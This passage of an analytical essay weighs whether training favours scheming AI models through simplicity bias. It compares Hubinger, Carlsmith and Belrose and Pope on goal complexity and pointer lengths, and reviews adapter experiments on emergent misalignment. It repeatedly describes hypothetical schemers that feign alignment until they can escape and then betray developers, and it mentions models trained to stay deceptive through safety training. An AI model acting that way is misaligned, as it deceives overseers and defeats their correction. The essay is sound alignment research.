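Hubinger also distinguishes between the most computation a model ever uses and the amount it uses on average. These differ in models that write out their reasoning, because such models can use more computation on hard problems than on easy ones. Pressure to keep the reasoning short would favor a low average. Hubinger thinks this pressure could help against deception on easy inputs, where deception only adds work, but not necessarily on hard ones, where the model has to reason at length anyway. He doesn't claim that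 it would improve generalization. Still, his concession about speed matters more for models that reason in writing than for the translation models in his graph.

### Belrose and Pope's objections

Belrose and Pope's essay mostly deals with arguments that count possible goals, but a shorter section covers simplicity. They first point out that "simple" is ambiguous. It can reasonably mean "has a short description", and if the description language gives short codes to likely outcomes, simple outcomes are automatically likely. But then we have to know the probabilities before we can work out the lengths, so we can't use an intuition that paperclips are simpler than human values to judge which goal is more likely.

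This objection, which resembles Carlsmith's warning about "trivial simplicity", applies to measures defined by probability, but not to description length in a language chosen beforehand, such as Python. Hubinger can avoid the circularity by using such a language, but he then has to show that training favors goals with short code. The experiments so far involve small functions and visual features.

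Belrose and Pope prefer to argue from biases that researchers have found in real networks. For example, they say that a modern deep network behaves like a collection of shallower ones. In many such networks, each layer adds its result to a running total, so information can bypass any layer. A network with three layers has eight routes from input to output, and only one goes through all three. With 50 layers, the average route goes through 25. Belrose and Pope infer that networks would find it hard to implement scheming, which seems to involve long chains of if-then reasoning.

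This point relies on the number of steps a computation takes in sequence, which is a kind of computation time. Belrose and Pope therefore agree with Hubinger that this measure counts against scheming, but they disagree about how much it matters. The answer depends on whether scheming requires longer chains of reasoning than the other things a capable model does. A model that can plan a large software project must already manage long chains, so a few more steps may make little difference. Models that write out their reasoning can also take more steps than one pass through the network allows, because each word they write becomes input for the next pass. Written reasoning is easier to inspect, although Hubinger warns that a schemer could write whatever would reassure its developers.

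Belrose and Pope also cite the bias toward smooth, low-frequency functions. A schemer would behave well until it noticed subtle signs that it was no longer in a test environment and could escape, and then it would behave very differently. This argument depends on worst-case sensitivity, not average sensitivity. A function of seven binary digits that answers "yes" to one input and "no" to the other 127 is like a schemer with a single trigger. Of the 896 ways to choose an input and change one digit, only 14 alter the answer. The average sensitivity is therefore 1/64, far below the 1/7 for a function that just copies the first digit. But at the trigger, changing any digit alters the answer, so the worst-case sensitivity is as high as it is for parity.

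A rare change of behavior adds almost no complexity by the average measure. Some of the better evidence that training favors smooth functions uses averages, such as the effective degree that Zhang and colleagues measured, so Belrose and Pope would need evidence that training also works against isolated exceptions.

Abrupt changes in a network's output aren't unusual, since a single "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question. Networks learn such changes because training rewards them. Training can't reward a betrayal that happens only after training ends, so a bias toward smoothness might still make betrayal less likely. The same change in behavior may add nothing to code length, however, because the schemer has one goal throughout, and that goal gives it reason to cooperate while its developers can correct it and to stop once they can't.

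They also say that no plausible account of training's biases gives reason to expect scheming. In their view, the literature on scheming grew out of speculation by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no real computer could carry out. It considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. They consider the brain a better comparison, and note that its language area does not pretend to process language in pursuit of some hidden aim. But the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true, and a language area is more like a system that only predicts text than like an agent trained to carry out long plans.

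Belrose and Pope's final point is a parody of the simplicity argument for scheming. A network that overfits does well only on its training data, so it can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalizes has to do complicated things with them. By this reasoning, overfitting is "simpler", so SGD should tend to produce it. Since networks usually do generalize, Belrose and Pope conclude that this form of argument is unsound and that the simplicity argument for scheming should be rejected too.

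The parody works only if we measure the complexity of a program's behavior on new inputs and ignore the rest of the program. Suppose a network learns from 1,000 examples to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. A program that memorizes the examples and answers 0 to everything else has a very short rule for new inputs, but it needs about 6,600 bits to store the 1,000 answers. Multiplying and taking the remainder takes one line of code. The program that generalizes is therefore much simpler when measured by the description length of the whole program.

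Hubinger takes the whole model into account, but he assumes that everything apart from the objective is equally complex for every candidate. That assumption would be false in the parody, because the memorizing program needs a long table and the other program doesn't. The parody is therefore a good reason to question steps 1 and 2 of his argument, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Average sensitivity is also a problem for Belrose and Pope's argument about low-frequency functions. If the training examples are rare among all possible inputs, a program that memorizes them and answers 0 to everything else has a very low average sensitivity. A bias toward low average sensitivity alone would therefore favor memorizing. To be consistent with the fact that networks generalize, their argument needs a measure that counts isolated exceptions heavily.

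### The dispute over formalisms

Hubinger argued in the comments on the essay that Belrose and Pope had gone wrong by counting possible networks without a well-defined mathematical model of what they were counting. He gave the example of data points that lie on a line. More programs learn the line than memorize the points, even though a program that memorizes can do anything elsewhere, because learning the line takes fewer bits and leaves more room for comments or other idle code. If programs are 1,000 bits long, the line takes 100 bits and memorizing the points takes 600, then the line leaves 900 bits free, which allows 2^900 programs, while memorizing leaves 400 and allows 2^400. A program chosen at random from these will almost certainly have learned the line.

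Hubinger said he used description length because it is easy to reason about, and that it captures some important facts about how networks generalize but is badly wrong in other respects. He didn't insist on it, but he objected that Belrose and Pope were not using any consistent formalism. He wanted a formalism to at least predict that networks generalize, because they do.

Belrose replied that training adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time the developers have already fixed, rather than searching through programs or circuits of different lengths. Belrose argued that priors based on program length, circuit size or speed therefore don't apply, and that relying on an obviously incorrect formalism is worse than relying on none. Belrose was willing to accept that Solomonoff induction could lead to scheming, but took this as a reason not to use it as a model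 of real training. Hubinger said it was easy to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and Belrose asked for an example.

Hubinger's requirement rules out any measure that predicts memorizing. It doesn't help much in choosing among the remaining measures, because a schemer's goal and the specified goal are both structured, and a measure can meet the requirement and still rank them wrongly. Hubinger compared using a formalism to running a proof checker, which shows whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not whether the assumptions are true.

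Belrose's reply establishes that shorter code has no direct advantage under SGD, since every candidate has the same number of parameters and does the same amount of arithmetic. Description length could still matter indirectly. An algorithm with a short description might leave more of the network's parameters free to vary, much as a short program leaves room for idle code, and so occupy a larger volume of parameter space. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that simple functions tend to have larger volumes in small networks, but nobody has shown that the same is true of goals.

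Belrose and Hubinger would both accept an argument based on the parameters of real networks, but neither had one. Belrose suggested starting from the Gaussian-process description of very wide networks, which Mingard and colleagues used to estimate the results of random sampling. Hubinger said this was exactly the kind of argument he liked, but that it is hard to get from such low-level properties to something like deception, and that researchers don't yet understand parameter space well enough to make such arguments effectively. Belrose answered that nobody seemed to have made one for scheming. Belrose's later work with Scherlis on estimating volume is a step toward such an argument, although it measures whole networks and doesn't separate out their goals.

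Hubinger said he had become more optimistic about settling the question with experiments. He and his colleagues had trained models to behave deceptively and then put them through safety training, which removed the deception from small models but not large ones. He considered this strong evidence that training won't simply remove deceptive reasoning as needless complexity. Another commenter objected that the researchers had trained the deception in directly, so the result reveals little about deceptive reasoning that a model develops in pursuit of some other goal.

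Some of these disagreements go away once people say which measure they mean. In a later discussion below the same essay, one commenter argued that training should favor simple goals and that the long-term planning involved in deception counts against it. Another pointed out that Solomonoff induction ignores running time, so the extra planning is a disadvantage only if training favors speed. The first commenter agreed that they had assumed this without saying so. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) similarly traces many disagreements about alignment to the different simplified spaces in which people picture future AI systems.

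The table lists the main claims with the measure and the assumption behind each.

| Author | Measure | Claim | Assumption that carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Code length | Schemers are simplest once the specified goal is complicated enough | Everything except the objective is equally complex, and pointers get longer as the specified goal gets more complicated |
| Hubinger | Computation time | Schemers are slower, but training will move away from favoring speed | Results about the size of models also apply to running time |
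| Belrose and Pope | Description length in a language fitted to likely outcomes | "Simpler" only means "more likely" | Nobody has an independent measure that predicts what training produces |
| Belrose and Pope | Number of steps in sequence | Networks would find scheming hard to implement | Scheming needs longer chains of reasoning than other advanced abilities |
| Belrose and Pope | Sensitivity | Training works against a sudden change of behavior | Training penalizes rare exceptions, not just high average sensitivity |
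| Belrose and Pope | Complexity of behavior on new inputs only | The simplicity argument for scheming would also predict overfitting | The argument for scheming ignores the rest of the model, as the parody does |
| Hubinger, in the comments | Any formalism that predicts generalization | Counting possible networks without a formalism leads to mistakes | A measure that predicts generalization also ranks goals correctly |
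| Belrose, in the comments | Properties of a fixed-size network's parameters | Priors over program length don't apply to training | Description length has no indirect effect through volume |

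## Does a goal take up only a small fraction of a large model under every measure?

Hubinger's argument implies that the schemer has an advantage, but not how large it is. Carlsmith tries to bound the advantage by estimating how much of a large model a goal could occupy. He estimates the space needed to store a concept such as honesty and, separately, the space needed to aim at a concept the model already has. Both are a tiny fraction of the model.

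### Storing a concept and pointing to it

The first estimate starts from the observation that models like GPT-4 represent a great many human concepts with something like a trillion parameters. Suppose at most 1% of those parameters, or 10 billion, store concepts about as complex as honesty, and the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then

10,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters per concept.

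If honesty took a million parameters to represent as a goal in a trillion-parameter model, and the simplest goal that could motivate scheming took only one, a schemer would save at most 999,999 parameters by not having honesty as its goal, or about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith thinks the estimate is conservative, since an unabridged dictionary has around 500,000 words.

A million parameters is an upper limit for the average concept. Honesty could need more than the average, particularly if we count the concepts it depends on, such as belief and intention. In the worst case, it would depend on all the other concepts and account for the full 1%, which is still a small fraction but ten thousand times the original estimate.

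The second estimate matters more, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It has to understand what its developers want in order to fake it. Suppose the concept takes a million parameters, an honest model needs 50 more to make honesty its goal, and a schemer needs 40 more to aim at something else it already understands. Both models need the million, so the schemer uses only ten fewer parameters in total. When every candidate model has to understand the specified goal, they can differ only in how many parameters they need beyond that understanding.

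Hubinger's talk illustrates what that complexity is needed for. Early in training, a model might choose actions using a crude gold-coin detector that makes mistakes. Later, its world model contains an accurate concept of gold coins, which it needs for planning. SGD can then gradually replace the detector with the pointer, a connection from the accurate concept to whatever chooses the model's actions.

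To estimate the length of a pointer, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, that could serve as goals. Each concept can be given its own string of 50 bits, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, a 50-bit pointer takes 50 parameters, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

The number of concepts hardly affects this result, since doubling it adds only one bit to the pointer. With 10,000 concepts a pointer would take 14 bits, and with 2^100 it would take 100. The assumption that the model's code is reasonably efficient matters more. A network might represent each concept as a direction in its activations, and writing out one direction could take 10,000 parameters instead of 50. That is still only a hundred-millionth of the model.

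Pointers to complicated concepts might be longer than pointers to simple ones. Carlsmith illustrates this with a model that keeps its concepts in a numbered database, simplest first. "Pleasure" might be number 15, which takes 4 bits to write, and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, might be number 125,355, which takes 17. He doubts that networks work this way, but he thinks the best simplicity argument for scheming has roughly this form. If the specified goal is number 12,634 and some suitable long-term goal is among the first 100, an honest model's pointer takes 14 bits and a schemer's takes at most 7. The schemer's goal is simpler, but the difference is negligible compared with the size of the model.

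Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, also use conditional complexity, which they describe as "description complexity given a good world model". By this measure, they consider the goal of predicting the next word almost trivial to encode. They are less confident about a goal like satisfying human preferences, because the model needs a rule for inferring those preferences from facts about the world. A pointer would be shorter than the full rule but might still take many bits. For example, it might have to specify whether people's preferences are what they say, what they choose, or what they would choose after reflection.

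They don't say how many bits they have in mind, but the fraction would be large only if the number were very large. A 10,000-bit pointer would take up a hundred-millionth of a model containing a trillion bits. The schemer's goal also has to be specified to some extent. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model that wants paperclips must have some way of telling how many paperclips there are in any possible state of the world.

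### A world model that works things out at run time

The second estimate assumes that the model has a stored concept to point to. In the comments on Hubinger's talk, a reader questioned this part of his argument, asking why an honest model couldn't point to what the developers want if a schemer's world model already includes it. The reader later reported that Hubinger had persuaded them in conversation. Hubinger argued that a strong enough bias toward simplicity might leave very little in the stored world model, perhaps just the laws of physics. The model would work out everything else while running, including what its developers want. An honest model would then have no stored concept to point to and would need the whole specified goal written into its weights, while a schemer would need only a simple goal and could derive the rest.

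If this were right, the goal might not be a small fraction of the model. Suppose the laws of physics and a planning procedure take 10,000 bits together, and the specified goal takes 5,000. The goal is then a third of the honest model. This could be true even if the network has a trillion parameters, because a large network can implement an algorithm with a short description.

Today's large models, by contrast, store an enormous amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Random data can't be compressed, so any description of a network that stores a billion bits of it must be roughly a billion bits or longer. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which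 tested factual knowledge, found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter and predicted that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge. Much of what a language model knows, such as people's dates of birth, could not be derived from the laws of physics in the time the model takes to answer.

A pointer to a concept may still be simple even if the model works the concept out at run time. Every network computes its activations afresh for each input, and a pointer needs only a predictable place where the result appears, so that later layers can read it. A schemer needs such a place too, since it acts on the same result.

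Hubinger's reply is stronger for a model that works out its developers' wishes through long written reasoning, which may take a different form each time. But a model that understands language can also use words as pointers. "Do what your developers intend" is about six tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes at most 17 bits, so the phrase takes about 100 bits. Hubinger's worry that short pointers go wrong in unusual situations applies to this phrase too. Adding a thousand words of clarification would bring the total to roughly 20,000 bits, still very little for a large model.

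The reply therefore describes what might happen if only simplicity mattered, which is far from the case for current models. It would become more relevant if developers built small models that looked up or derived most of what they needed.

### The fraction under each measure

For description length, the small-fraction claim holds as long as the model stores a lot of information. Carlsmith's conversion of one parameter per bit is about right. Morris and colleagues measured an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added little. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits in a different setup, so the figure depends on the test. Across this range, a 50-bit pointer would fill between 13 and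 64 parameters.

The claim also holds for parameter simplicity, although it isn't obvious which parameters a goal "uses". Suppose a model makes honesty its goal by connecting its existing concept of honesty to its choice of actions. Counting only the connection gives tens or perhaps thousands of parameters, and counting the concept as well gives about a million. Either is a small fraction of a trillion-parameter model. The fraction becomes large only if we count every parameter that helps the model achieve the goal. That would include the parameters for its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan, which it would need for other goals too.

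To measure the fraction by parameter-space volume, we would take all the parameter settings that give a model certain abilities and find what share of them produce a model that pursues a particular goal. If the share is one in 2^50, the goal takes up 50 bits, which we would divide by the number of bits for the whole network. For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that number at 1.2 billion, or nearly 40 bits per parameter. This is about ten times the storage capacity per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, so the size of the whole network depends heavily on which measure we use.

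Nobody has made this comparison for goals. Scherlis and Belrose's method distinguishes networks only by their predictions, and a schemer and an honest model could make the same predictions on all the training data. To tell them apart, researchers would have to identify situations in which the two behave differently and include them.

There is also no reason to expect the difference in volume to be around 50 bits, Carlsmith's figure. Suppose a network has a billion parameters and one goal leaves each of them 0.1% more room to vary than another goal does. The volumes then differ by a factor of 1.001^1,000,000,000, or about 2^1,440,000, which is a difference of 1.44 million bits. That is nearly 30,000 times Carlsmith's figure, but at 40 bits per parameter it is still only about one part in 28,000 of the total. The example is invented, but it shows that an estimate based on pointers can't simply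 be applied to volume.

If complexity is measured by sensitivity, a goal's fraction of a model may be meaningless, because the sensitivities of a network's parts don't add up to the sensitivity of the whole. Suppose two parts of a network each compute the parity of the same seven digits, and the output shows whether the two results match. Each part has the highest possible sensitivity, but the results always match, so the output never changes and the whole network has a sensitivity of zero. Calculating either part's fraction of the whole would then mean dividing by zero.

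We can compare the whole network's sensitivity under one goal with its sensitivity under another. The result depends on whether we measure average or worst-case sensitivity, since a goal that changes a model's behavior only in one rare situation barely affects the average but can greatly raise the worst case.

Computation time has to be counted separately for each input. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a programming problem might spend 50 of them, or 0.5%, considering whether to cooperate. If it spends the same 50 tokens on a question that needs only a 20-token answer, they make up most of the computation. The fraction depends on the task, and making the model larger doesn't reliably shrink it. Computation time also matters for Hubinger's reply about run-time reasoning, because a model that derived its developers' wishes from physics would need less storage but an immense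 amount of computation each time.

### How small a change can redirect a trained model?

Recent experiments give some idea of how small a change can redirect a model. Many of them use adapters, which leave a model's original weights alone and add a small trainable correction. In the most common kind, LoRA, the correction to a grid of weights is the product of two much thinner grids, whose width is called the rank. If a layer takes in 5,000 numbers and puts out 5,000, its full grid has 25 million weights, while a rank-one adapter for it has 10,000.

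Researchers have used rank-one adapters to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a setup from Turner and colleagues (2025) to reproduce the effect with a single rank-one adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. After training on risky financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers to harmless questions unrelated to finance. An adapter of the size in the example above would be roughly a millionth of the model.

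The adapter may have changed how the model answers more than it changed anything we should call a goal. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the corrected model could become misaligned again. They also ran a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests and saw no strong effect.

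In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) varied the size of the change. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code.

| Adapter rank | Broadly misaligned answers | Insecure code when asked to program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

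The smallest adapter had the broadest effect. Training all the model's parameters on the same data produced only about 0.3% misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter doesn't have enough room to learn the narrow skill properly, so training uses a pattern of activations already in the model that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones. They could detect this pattern before the model had any training as an assistant. When they added it to a model that had never learned to write insecure code, 2.83% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random patterns.

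This explanation doesn't account for every result. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no such peak at rank one when trained on the same code. Training all the parameters on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, in about 22% of answers. Steering the model away from the pattern during that training made the misalignment worse, so the pattern doesn't simply switch the model between a good goal and a bad one.

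The smallest changes come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built corrections from the model's own weights and fixed random grids, so training only had to choose how much of each to add. Training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a set of school math problems from 76% to 91%. Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and are about one six-hundred-millionth of the model's parameter count.

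This gives an upper limit on a conditional description length, because anyone who has the original model can reconstruct the improved one from 208 bits plus a fixed recipe for building the corrections. Part of the gain may be superficial. The same untrained model scored 88.2% on these problems in another comparison in the paper, which suggests that the result depends on how one prompts the model or reads its answers. Across six math tests, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the improvement from training the whole model. The researchers tested only math, and they suspect that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

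Learning from rewards also puts little information into a model. The math training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set. Each attempt was marked right or wrong, so the marks contained at most 90,000 bits. That is far more than enough to pick out one of a model's existing concepts, but too little to specify a new concept that takes a million bits, unless the problems themselves supply the rest.

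All these figures are for redirecting an existing model, not for forming a goal from nothing. Pretraining had already given the models their concepts, their knowledge of math and, apparently, a representation of misaligned behavior. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the benefit, as expected if larger models already contain more of what the task requires. The results therefore support the idea that a goal can add very little complexity to an existing model, but they don't bear on Carlsmith's first estimate.

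These experiments also show only that some changes in a model's behavior require little change to the model. A model might already have a pattern for villainous answers but no equally convenient pattern for what its developers want. To compare the two sides in the scheming debate, researchers would need to find the smallest change that makes a model pursue the specified goal and the smallest that makes it a schemer, but none of these experiments measured either.

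### Goals that are not separate parts

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope treat a model's "goal" as our summary of its behavior, which results from many learned habits that different situations trigger. This conflicts with talk of the fraction a goal takes up, which suggests that a goal is a separate part of the model. Under the heading "Goal slots are expensive", they explain why they don't expect SGD to produce a part that holds a goal and lets it be swapped freely. A model with such a part would have to keep information and skills that are useless for its present goal, in case it needs them for another. It also couldn't take shortcuts that work only for the present goal. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that specializing in one or a few things takes relatively few resources, while full flexibility takes many. They add that training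 a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a part that looks like a goal may not determine what the system does. Suppose that in a hospital system, a language model proposes plans for an operation, a second program estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its apparent goal is to avoid lawsuits. With enough proposals, they expect it to choose plans that score well only because of the second program's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's managers to cancel all surgery. The system's behavior depends on the proposals and the scoring program's mistakes as well as on the supposed goal.

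If they are right, "the complexity of the goal" may not refer to anything we can measure by itself, and neither Carlsmith's million parameters nor his 50 bits would be the size of a real component. Carlsmith also has doubts about the picture of pointers and databases, and he allows that a model's pursuit of goals may be "messy".

We can take two whole models that behave as if they had different goals and ask how much extra information it takes to turn one into the other. For this comparison, we don't need to assume that a model stores its goal in any particular place. The adapter experiments measure this kind of difference for some kinds of behavior. The objection therefore leaves only a claim about how much two models differ, and that difference could be small even if each model's goal is spread throughout its network.

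How short a goal's description is depends on how specialized the model has become. An agent that has learned only to run to the right and dodge obstacles may have no concept of a coin for a goal to refer to, and giving it a new goal could mean retraining much of the network. Large language models, by contrast, learn from text by people with many different aims, and developers then train them to carry out whatever task a user sets. These models already have much of what Millidge says flexibility requires, because developers reward flexibility. If developers instead trained such a model for a long time on one kind of work, its habits might come to fit that work so closely that changing its goal would again take a lot of retraining.

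## Does a small fraction mean a small effect on which goal training selects?

The difference between two goals can be a tiny part of a large model and still decide which goal the model learns. Suppose a schemer's goal takes 50 fewer bits than the developers' intended goal, the largest difference that Carlsmith's estimate of pointer length allows. Those 50 bits could have a very large effect or almost none, depending on why training favors simple solutions.

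### Saving capacity or sampling

Carlsmith describes two ways simplicity could affect selection. In one, which he calls "contributors to reward", a simpler algorithm helps the model score well by leaving more parameters for other skills. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to expect a simplicity bias, and it makes the fraction of parameters freed the right number to look at. Suppose that adding 1% to a model's parameters lowers its error by 0.1%. Freeing 50 parameters in a trillion would then lower the error by about five parts in a trillion, and by less in a bigger model. Such a small gain seems unlikely to affect which goal training selects.

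In the other, simplicity is an "extra criterion" that acts independently of reward. Random parameters tend to give simple functions, so if training works like random sampling among the networks that fit the data, it will share that tendency. The simplest version makes the probability of a solution proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its description length in bits. For two solutions A and B that fit equally well,

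P(A) / P(B) = 2^(K_B − K_A).

Everything the two models have in common cancels out, so their relative likelihood depends only on the absolute gap in complexity. If A is 10 bits simpler than the other model, it is about 1,000 times as likely. If it is 50 bits simpler, it is about 10^15 times as likely, whether the models have a million parameters or a trillion.

Under this rule, a gap that is negligible as a fraction can still decide which model training selects. In Carlsmith's database example, the schemer's pointer was at least 7 bits shorter than the honest model's, so sampling would make the schemer at least 128 times as likely. Carlsmith's position is consistent, because he declines to assume that SGD follows this rule. But his estimate of the fraction is an answer to the simplicity argument only if simplicity matters mainly because it saves capacity, or if the sampling bias is weak.

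Carlsmith also gives a reason to doubt that a general bias toward simplicity would extend to goals. Networks may favor simple functions partly because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so favoring them improves prediction. But a model's goal isn't a prediction, and there is no "true goal" to discover. He compares a preference for simple goals to that of someone who thinks morality has no right answers but still likes simple moral rules because simple theories tend to be right elsewhere. This argument weakens one explanation for a preference for simple goals, but it doesn't rule the preference out, because SGD adjusts all of a network's parameters in the same way, with no obvious exemption for the ones that hold a goal.

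### How far underwater?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger contrasts a gap of 10 bits with one of 10,000, which he describes as numbers of "bits underwater". This contrast assumes something like sampling. In the comments on the talk, Thomas Larsen asked how much it would help if training pushed two or four times as hard against deception. Hubinger answered that this was only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were that small in either direction for almost any training setup. Equating a doubling of pressure with one bit makes sense if each bit halves a model's chances.

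If the intended model is 10 bits behind, about one training run in a thousand will produce it. Developers could in principle keep training until they got one, although they would also need some way to recognize it. If it is 10,000 bits behind, the chance is about one in 10^3,010, and no feasible number of runs would be enough. Both gaps are tiny fractions of a large model, so developers can't tell from the fraction which one they face. Carlsmith's pointer estimate is more useful as a limit on the absolute gap. Fifty bits is far closer to 10 than to 10,000, but under full-strength sampling the intended model would still have only about a one in 10^15 chance.

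Robert Kirk argued in the same comments that the gap is smaller than Hubinger thinks, because an honest model could use as its goal the same pointer to the training objective that a schemer needs for planning. Kirk also suggested, more tentatively, that turning a short-term goal into a long-term one may not be so easy. For example, a model might have learned to start wrapping up its work near the end of an episode, and that habit has no obvious long-term version. If he is right on either point, the gap shrinks, and under sampling each bit removed from it doubles the intended model's odds relative to the schemer's.

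### One simple goal or many complicated ones

Some arguments for scheming appeal to the number of goals that could motivate it, and others to how simple such a goal can be. With probabilities proportional to 2^(−K), these are two ways of adding up the same weights. Suppose 2^20 different goals, or about a million, would each lead to scheming, and each takes 50 bits. Their total weight is

2^20 × 2^(−50) = 2^(−30),

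which is the weight of a single 30-bit goal.

Suppose a goal is written as a 50-bit code in which the first 30 bits mean "pursue the following thing in the long term" and the last 20 specify the thing. Any setting of the last 20 bits gives a schemer, so only the first 30 have to come out right. The number of possible schemers (about a million) and the number of bits needed to get one of them (30) aren't separate pieces of evidence, because both follow from the last 20 bits being free to vary.

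Schemers can also be more likely as a group than the intended model when each one is less likely on its own. If the intended goal takes 35 bits, it is 15 bits simpler than each of these schemers' goals, which makes the intended model about 33,000 times as likely as any one schemer. But the million schemers together are still 32 times as likely as the intended model.

The greater number of complex goals balances the bias toward simple ones only when that bias has exactly the right strength. Let a goal's probability fall off as 2^(−aK), where a is the strength of the bias. The table compares one 30-bit goal first with one 50-bit goal, and then with all million 50-bit goals.

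| Strength of the bias (a) | Odds for the 30-bit goal against one 50-bit goal | Odds for the 30-bit goal against a million 50-bit goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 10^12 to 1 | About 10^6 to 1 |
| 1 | About 10^6 to 1 | Even |
| 0.5 | About 1,000 to 1 | About 1 to 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 4 to 1 | About 1 to 260,000 |

Training always favors the simpler goal over any single rival, but when the bias is weak, the number of rivals matters much more than their length. A weak bias also shrinks the effect of Carlsmith's 50 bits, from a factor of 10^15 to 32 when a is 0.1.

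Mingard and colleagues found something similar in small networks. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the networks with the stronger bias, the probability of each function fell just fast enough to cancel this growth, so random draws were spread fairly evenly across levels of complexity. Drawing the parameters from a wider range weakens the bias. The simplest functions were then still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that most draws produced one. Networks trained from these starting points also generalized much worse when the target function was simple. So a bias can make one function vastly more probable than another and still be too weak to make most draws simple.

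Converting bits to odds is also a problem because the rule that probability is proportional to 2^(−K) comes from an idealized computer that runs random programs. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) explains that simple outputs must have high probability on such a machine. Other systems may obey only the upper bound described earlier. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a sign of this kind of bias. A goal could therefore be 10 bits simpler than another and still be less likely, if few settings of the network's parameters implement it.

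### When one goal scores slightly better

The competing models considered so far fit the training data equally well. Mingard and colleagues treat the data as a filter that keeps only the functions that get every training example right. *Deep lifts* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise considers networks drawn at random from those that fit their training data. After this filtering, only the network's built-in bias can distinguish between the remaining candidates.

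Scherlis and Belrose describe a softer rule, in which a network's probability also falls as its total error rises. With K bits of description and D bits of error on each of n examples, as in the compression theory described earlier, a model's weight is proportional to

2^(−K − nD).

Suppose the model with the intended goal takes 50 more bits to describe than the schemer but saves 0.001 bits per example. After 50,000 examples, the two are equally likely. After a million, the intended model has saved 1,000 bits, which far outweighs the schemer's 50-bit advantage. Pakman and colleagues describe a related trade-off for networks found by random guessing, where the amount of data needed to learn a rule grows only with the logarithm of the rule's rarity. A rule a thousand times as rare therefore needs only a fixed amount of extra data.

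Some evidence suggests that language-model training involves a trade-off of this kind. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studied models that learn tasks from examples in their input. The models could rely on the particular tasks they had seen in training or use a method that works for the whole range of tasks. Their strategy changed with the variety of tasks and the amount of training, and a formula that weighs each strategy's error against its complexity could predict the changes. However, these strategies were ways of making predictions, not goals.

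A small difference in performance could favor either a schemer or an honest model. A schemer might sometimes misjudge what its developers want, or waste effort planning its betrayal. An honest model might have a slightly inaccurate pointer, as Hubinger expects. Either flaw could outweigh the 50-bit simplicity gap if it slightly lowered the model's performance on each of many examples. The gap determines which model training selects only if the two perform almost equally well.

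The same formula could make even Carlsmith's tiny saving of capacity matter. Suppose a language model's error is 2 bits per token. Five trillionths of that is 10^(−11) bits, which adds up to 100 bits over 10 trillion tokens. An ideal sampler would take this into account. Real training probably doesn't, because SGD estimates the direction of improvement from a small batch of data at each step, and the noise in those estimates would hide such a small difference. The formula also fits prediction better than reinforcement learning, because rewards aren't probabilities and there is no fixed way to convert them into bits.

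### Would training produce a hydrogen maximizer?

Carlsmith points out an odd consequence of a strong bias toward simplicity. If training selects very hard for simple goals, favors schemers because their goals can be simpler, and the path it takes doesn't matter, then we should expect a schemer with an extremely simple long-term goal, even if that goal had nothing to do with its training. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest such goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins would end up with that goal. Carlsmith is skeptical of this, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path. Stories about schemers usually give them goals closer to their training, such as having as much gold as possible over all time.

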